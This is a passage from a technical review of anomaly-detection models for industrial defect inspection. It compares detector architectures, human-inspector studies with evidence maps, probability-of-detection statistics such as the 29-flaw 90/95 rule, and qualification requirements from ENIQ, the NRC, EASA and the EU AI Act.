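SuperADD also restricts the image area that can affect each feature, by cutting each image into overlapping windows of 640 by 640 pixels and processing them separately. This improved results for most products, but not for fabric and vials. Rice, walnuts and wall plugs can lie anywhere in the image, and a network that processes the whole image at once may flag an empty area only because that area was never empty in training. The windows are far too large for an auditor to identify which scratch mattered, but the results show that limiting context can help a very large pretrained transformer.

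INP-Former has a different kind of constraint: it must reconstruct an image's features from six lists of numbers, called prototypes, which it extracts from the image and which are meant to describe its normal content. Flaws should be hard to reconstruct from a summary of normal material, so a large reconstruction error signals a flaw. Liang and Osorio Rivera compared this with a version that could use all the image's features. On MVTec AD 2, the restricted version scored 4.9 points higher on image-level ROC-AUC and 11 points higher on AU-PRO. However, they trained each version only once, and on cans the restriction lowered AU-PRO by 6 points.

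How strong a constraint should be depends on the images. On the old collection, the detector scored 98.4% with one prototype and 99.7% with six, but on the new one, a single prototype did better on most measures, including AU-PRO on both secret test sets. The network computes these prototypes afresh for every image, and nobody has checked what they represent, so they don't make the detector interpretable in the way that examples chosen by an expert might.

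### Convolutional networks and transformers on small datasets

Convolution should help most when training images are few, because it builds in structure that a less constrained network would have to learn. A clean test would pretrain both kinds of network in the same way, train each several times on the same few hundred inspection images, and report confidence intervals. The closest comparisons each omit at least one of these steps.

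*MATCH* (2026) tested one detector with two sets of pretrained features on Real-IAD, a collection of industrial parts photographed from several angles. The convolutional WideResNet gave scores similar to or better than those of a small DINOv3 transformer and needed less computation, even though DINOv3 was pretrained on far more images. This favours convolution, but the test can't isolate the effect of the architecture because the pretraining differed, and a larger transformer might have done better.

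*Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) compared several detectors under one protocol. PatchCore had the best image-level ROC-AUC on MVTec AD, while a large DINOv2 transformer had the best on VisA, another industrial collection. The larger transformer wasn't consistently better at locating flaws. *SubspaceAD* gained nothing by switching from DINOv2 to a seven-billion-parameter DINOv3.

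Pretraining seems to matter at least as much as size. In the Dinomaly2 experiments, the transformers that were better at recognising everyday photographs were also better at detecting anomalies, and this relation accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Convolution can't explain the differences, because all of those networks were transformers.

The clearest statistics come from *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026), which tested only convolutional networks. *RobustDefect-LLM* trained four networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, on 1,259 photographs of steel with six kinds of defect and tested them on 270 others.

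| Network | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 99.3% | 98.2% to 100% |
| DenseNet121 | 98.9% | 97.4% to 100% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.2% | 92.6% to 97.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 74.8% to 84.4% |

The top two networks are indistinguishable, as MobileNetV3-Large alone was right on three images and DenseNet121 alone on two. ResNet-50 was almost 20 points behind, although it has the same local filters and shared weights. It was also trained with a higher learning rate and a different optimiser, and its best version came in the ninth of ten permitted passes through the data, so it may still have been improving. The intervals don't account for this, because they cover only the choice of test images and each network was trained once. If convolutional networks can differ this much, a gap of a few points between one of them and one transformer is weak evidence about convolution.

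### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison trains the auditable model and the alternative on the same images, at the same resolution and with the same tuning effort. *ADer* (2024), a benchmark of fifteen detectors, warns that unequal training length, resolution and scoring can lead to wrong conclusions. Resolution alone can outweigh most of the accuracy losses from auditable design in the first table. When Heckler-Kram and colleagues enlarged PatchCore's images from 256 to 512 pixels a side, its AU-PRO rose from 28.8% to 41.9%.

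The models should also catch the same share of flaws before anyone compares their false alarms. An engineer could set each model's threshold so that it misses only 3 of 300 flawed images that weren't used to train either model, a sensitivity of 99%. The engineer would then count false alarms on a separate test set and check that the sensitivity holds there too, since a threshold that depends on three images is uncertain.

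Detecting a small difference in sensitivity between two models takes more flawed parts than most studies have. To have an 80% chance of telling a sensitivity of 97% from one of 95%, a team would need about 1,500 images of flawed parts per model if it tested the models on different images. It would usually need fewer if it tested both models on the same images and counted the images on which they disagreed.

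Evaluations should report results by flaw size, ideally in the units of the acceptance standard. In the INP-Former experiments, larger flaws got higher anomaly scores on both MVTec AD and VisA, so a detector can do well on average across all sizes and still miss the smallest flaws. An auditable design that loses one point overall may lose nothing on large pores and a lot on hairline cracks, or the reverse.

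The last requirement is a test on images taken under different conditions. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures. Scores fell by 1.7 to 16 points, and the ranking of the detectors sometimes changed. The best steel classifier's score fell from 99.3% to 87.8% when Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya degraded the images mildly, and below 40% when they degraded them more.

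Even then, the better design can depend on the measure. Under one of the new lighting conditions in MVTec AD 2, INP-Former lost 1.7 points of image-level ROC-AUC with six prototypes and 5.1 with one. The AU-PRO losses were 9.3 points with six prototypes and 4.3 with one, so the six-prototype version was steadier at flagging flawed parts but less steady at locating the flaws. These differences are uncertain because each condition has only 4 to 12 images of sound parts per product, and a factory would need many more images from its own scanners to choose between the two versions.

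## What do inspectors and certifying bodies need from such a model?

In many factories, a person sees the model's result and makes the final decision, so how many flaws get through depends on more than the model's error rate. An evidence map may help that person catch the model's mistakes or may make those mistakes look convincing. Certifying bodies want proof that the whole procedure, including the person, finds the flaws it is supposed to find.

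### Factory workers with and without evidence maps

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In 2021, 48 workers each checked 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and the model's quality score, from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw an evidence map that highlighted suspected defects. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from the map.

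| | Score only | Score and map | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (mean of sensitivity and specificity) | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct model verdicts that workers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong model verdicts that workers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Typical time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | |

The map greatly improved workers' performance without slowing them down. But on average, workers with the map did only slightly better than the model alone, and workers without it did clearly worse than the model. Most of the benefit came from workers no longer overruling the model when it was right.

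The evidence that maps help people correct the model is weaker than the percentages suggest. The model's error rates imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 images, with two missed defects and three false alarms. Every worker saw the same five, so only two images tested whether a map helps someone find a defect that the model missed.

The defects were also easy to confirm. When a map highlights an empty spot on a circuit board, a worker can check that spot against the reference picture. A faint line in a tomographic slice is much harder to judge, even for experts. In addition, 14% of the boards were defective, far more than these workers normally see, and people may look less carefully when defects are rare. The experiment compared a map with no map, so it can't show whether a map from a model that is interpretable by design works better than a post-hoc map.

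### When a map supports a wrong verdict

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The map raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Both groups detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms.

Radiologists with maps followed more of the model's correct verdicts than those without (82.1% against 72.4%), but they also overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). The second difference is the opposite of the factory result. It again comes from about five images, and the study gives no significance test for it, so it may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that maps help people reject a wrong verdict only when they can easily check the highlighted spot. If so, inspecting a composite engine part is more like the X-ray task than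 the circuit-board task.

Results from other medical studies are also mixed. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found positive outcomes in 76 of 87 studies that compared people working alone with people using AI, but explanations and displays of uncertainty had both positive and negative effects.

The Idaho National Laboratory surveyed participants at a 2023 conference on nuclear plant instrumentation and found that they would probably be comfortable acting on a software recommendation without understanding the algorithm, if the software gave them enough information to trust it. That is reasonable if the trust is deserved, but a saliency map can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing.

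A factory could test this directly by mixing parts the model is known to misjudge into the normal work and counting how often inspectors overrule it, with and without the map. It would need far more than five such parts, and most should have flaws that the model missed, since those are the serious errors.

### Qualifying a method without looking inside it

Nobody can examine the features that a human inspector uses either, so industries that depend on inspection qualify a method mainly by testing whether it works. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) publishes qualification guidance for nuclear plants. The current version, *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), combines two kinds of evidence.

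A technical justification is a written case that the inspection can do its job. It may draw on physical reasoning, laboratory measurements, mathematical models and field experience. Practical trials use test pieces with known flaws, usually including those that experts judge hardest to find. A trial can be open, where the inspection team knows where the flaws are and has to explain its results, or blind, where the team doesn't know where they are. Before the assessment, the plant operator writes a specification listing the types and sizes of flaw that the inspection must find. An independent qualification body then assesses the technical justification and the trials against that specification.

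Detection depends on the size of the flaw. The probability of detection, POD(a), is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of size a. A common formula for it is

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + (m/a)^b)

where m is the size that the inspection finds half the time and b sets how steeply the curve rises. With m = 1 mm and b = 3, the inspection finds 11% of flaws 0.5 mm long, 50% of those 1 mm long, 89% at 2 mm and 96% at 3 mm. It reaches 90% at about 2.1 mm, a size that engineers write as a90.

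A team estimates this curve from a limited number of test flaws, so the true a90 could be larger than the estimate. The 90/95 criterion allows for this by using a90/95, the flaw size at which the team can claim a detection probability of at least 90% with 95% confidence. In the example, this might be 2.6 mm. An engineer can then assume that a flaw of that size has escaped detection, calculate how long it would take to grow to a dangerous length, and schedule the next inspection well before then. In *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, Lindgren describes work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and says that such decisions require statistical bounds on performance.

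### Why 29 flaws?

The simplest way to meet the criterion is to test 29 flaws of one size and find all of them. An inspection that detects only 90% of such flaws would find n in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.052 for 28 flaws and 0.047 for 29. The 95% confidence means that an inspection with a true detection rate of 90% or lower would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 29.

A single miss raises the number of flaws needed.

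| Claim, with 95% confidence | Misses | Flaws needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% detection | 0 | 29 |
| At least 90% detection | 1 | 46 |
| At least 90% detection | 2 | 61 |
| At least 99% detection | 0 | 299 |

Good inspections can easily fail this test too. An inspection with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 flaws, and one with a rate of 99% has a 75% chance. To pass reliably, a team therefore needs either a detection rate well above 90% or a test that uses more flaws and allows some misses.

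The calculation assumes that the flaws are independent and representative. Twenty-nine overlapping patches along one crack provide much less evidence than 29 separate flaws. Although the lower end of the interval for sensitivity was 93.6% for the plain ResNet-50 for ceramic engine parts, the result doesn't establish a 90/95 size for any kind of flaw, because the test patches came from four specimens and mixed flaws of different sizes.

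The rule also ignores false alarms, so a program that flagged everything would pass. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) tested Box, a commercial system from the company Trueflaw, on ultrasonic scans of welds between different metals. Box found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 37 of 40. The lower confidence bound was 81%, well short of 90%. Only 44% of the indications the team counted were real flaws, which implies about 47 false calls.

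Elen also reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that a newer version of Box found every flaw but made even more false calls. Finding forty out of forty flaws would easily satisfy the counting rule, provided the flaws were comparable and independent. But an inspector would still have to check all the false calls, and might become quicker to dismiss a real flaw.

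### Is passing the test enough?

There is a good case for accepting a model on the results of a blind trial, without requiring it to explain its decisions. The people who depend on a part need the inspection to find its flaws, and a blind trial measures how well it does so. An explanation can be persuasive and wrong, and requiring one could rule out a detector that misses fewer flaws, such as one built on a large transformer with opaque features.

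Human inspectors are hardly transparent or consistent themselves. EPRI (2025), a presentation on AI assistance from the Electric Power Research Institute in the US, lists fatigue, distraction and the lack of an independent review among the causes of missed flaws. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) states that inspectors may perform differently in the plant than in the trial, whereas software whose learning has stopped gives repeatable results.

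But repeatable results help only if the new data resemble the test data. Elen and colleagues trained a convolutional network on scans of a steel plate with four saw cuts and tested it on a section of steel pipe with three fatigue cracks. It missed all 128 flawed samples but still scored 73% accuracy because it passed all 352 sound ones. In another test, a network trained on the same plate found 97% of the flawed samples in a different pipe section, with no false alarms. Success on one new specimen is therefore weak evidence that a network will work on another.

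ENIQ accepts that proving detection of every kind of flaw by statistics alone is often impractical. For example, five types of flaw, four thicknesses and three orientations make 60 combinations, and testing 29 flaws in each would take 1,740 flaws. One purpose of the technical justification is to show that the results for the tested flaws would also hold for untested flaws.

Architectural priors could be useful to a certifying body. A team could cite shift equivariance to justify testing fewer positions, and small receptive fields to show that distant material cannot affect a local response. ENIQ expects the case for a machine-learning system to rest more on experiments than on physical reasoning, and these arguments would shift the balance slightly toward reasoning. The appendix of the same document mentions that convolution can introduce "location-invariance", but the document doesn't use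 this as evidence. Strides and borders weaken that invariance, so a team would have to measure it before relying on it.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

A qualification is valid only within stated limits. ENIQ asks for the range within which each "essential parameter" may vary. Essential parameters are the properties of the part, the flaws and the equipment that significantly affect the result. A certificate for equipment and procedures can stay valid indefinitely if nothing changes. The qualification body has to assess any technical change and may ask for further checks.

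It is hard to know which changes are technical. For example, the new resizing software raised one detector's misses from 4% to 26%, but nobody would have listed the resizing method as an essential parameter without first discovering that the detector responded to fine noise. An auditor who understands what a model's features depend on can write a better list of these parameters. This use of interpretability is more modest than explaining each verdict, but it may be more valuable.

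ENIQ suggests watching the rate of false calls as an early warning. Sound material is far more common than flaws, so the first sign of unfamiliar data should be more false calls. This check is sensible but incomplete. The network that missed every fatigue crack made no false calls, so a factory that watched only for a rise would not have noticed the problem. It would be safer to also rescan a few parts with known flaws at regular intervals and check that their scores haven't fallen.

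### What the rules ask about explanations

ENIQ asks for a description of the algorithm detailed enough to assess how it might fail, training data that represent both flaws and harmless features, and separate data for the final test. It doesn't ask for interpretable features or explanations to users, nor does it expect a team to justify every parameter of a trained model, which it treats like any other software once training has ended. The practical trial should be blind. The qualification body may demand that the system find every flaw at or above the target size, and may add smaller flaws to see how much margin there is.

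ENIQ also concludes in its guidance that a model needs to be qualified however it is used. This applies even when an inspector analyses all the data and the model independently checks the result, because the model's output could still influence the inspector.

In the United States, the question is still at the research stage. Elen and colleagues focus on detection and false calls, and leave methods for explaining models to future work. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists a January meeting with industry whose agenda included talks on developing a qualification protocol for AI, human factors, and the regulator's view of machine learning in inspection.

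Aviation regulators come closest to asking for explanations. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that a system performs safely and reliably within its declared limits. It also wants users, organisations and authorities to have the information they need to understand the system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. The level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. An engineer could probably satisfy this with a post-hoc map and clear documentation, since the summary does not require internal features to have names.

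Unlike ENIQ, EASA may exempt a tool from qualification, but only if people verify its outputs fully and independently. Having an inspector look at every flagged part does not meet this condition, because the inspector never sees the parts that the model passed. Even an inspector who looks at every part may not be independent after seeing the model's map, as the radiologists' results suggest.

These aviation rules aren't final. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a broader concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, that extends the guidance to systems that work with no person present.

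The specifications respond to the EU AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products that must be assessed by an outside body. The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A crack monitor built into a pressure vessel could well meet this definition. It is less clear that a model which stays in the factory is a component of the blade it inspects, so a manufacturer would need legal advice.

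The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust. Users must be able to interpret the output and use it properly, and overseers must be able to override the system and be aware that they may come to trust it too much. The Act doesn't prescribe interpretable features. The European Union has since postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026). In aviation, the requirements take effect through EASA's rules.

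| Source | Interpretable features | Explanations for users | Demonstrated performance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIQ | no | no | yes, in blind trials | recommended practice |
| Research for the NRC | future research | future research | main subject of the tests | no specific AI rule yet |
| EASA | no | yes, to suit the context | yes | proposals and guidance |
| EU AI Act | no | yes, enough to interpret the output | yes | law, with duties postponed |

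None of the four requires a network that is interpretable by design. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE*, which covers marine and offshore inspection among other kinds, lists explainability as one consideration alongside data quality, validation and human oversight. It leaves responsibility for the outcome with qualified people and organisations.

### Operators who can overrule the model

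A few systems already operate under such arrangements. *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a news item from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, reports that the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden was the first to use AI to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection. Trueflaw and EPRI developed the system, which checks the openings where tubes pass through the reactor vessel's lid. EPRI says AI-assisted analysis of a whole lid takes under three hours, or about two minutes per opening.

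Sandia National Laboratories in the United States relies more on its operators. Its inspectors look for hairline cracks, chips and voids in ceramic components for nuclear weapons, and used to spend up to an hour per part at a microscope. In the replacement described in *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026), optical and acoustic scanners take the images, and patch-based anomaly detection, the approach that PatchCore uses, marks whatever looks unusual. Operators see the raw and marked images side by side and can confirm the finding, override it or add a label. If neither the model nor the operator can classify an anomaly, the part goes to manual examination or engineering review.

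Training an operator now takes about a week instead of one to two years. Jesse Adamczyk, who leads the project, estimates that manual visual inspection in industry is roughly 80% effective. His team aims for a sensitivity above 99%, but Buntz reports no measured sensitivity. To demonstrate sensitivity above 99% with 95% confidence, the team would have to find 299 flaws without a miss. Some defects occur in one part in a thousand or fewer, so collecting 299 natural examples of one type would take about 300,000 parts or more. The team therefore makes some defects itself, for example by hitting a part with a hammer or putting marks on it. A hammer produces real cracks, but the model may respond quite differently to a surface mark than to an inclusion that formed during processing.

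The software sorts its findings by anomaly score, so an operator can often reject a bad part after looking at the first image. Passing a part is harder because a flaw the model missed has a low score and appears near the bottom of the list, and the operator has to decide how far down to look. The side-by-side display protects against false alarms much better than against misses. Adamczyk expects that Sandia may eventually ask whether it still needs the operator, which would make a measured miss rate even more important.

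The trade magazine Windtech International summed up the situation for wind-turbine blades in the title of an article, *Blade Inspection Runs on AI but No Rule Book Exists Yet*. A blade operator could still borrow a procedure from the nuclear industry, since ENIQ states that its principles apply equally to components outside nuclear plants. The operator would have to specify which cracks matter, test the model blind on blades with known damage, and repeat the test when the drone or camera changes.
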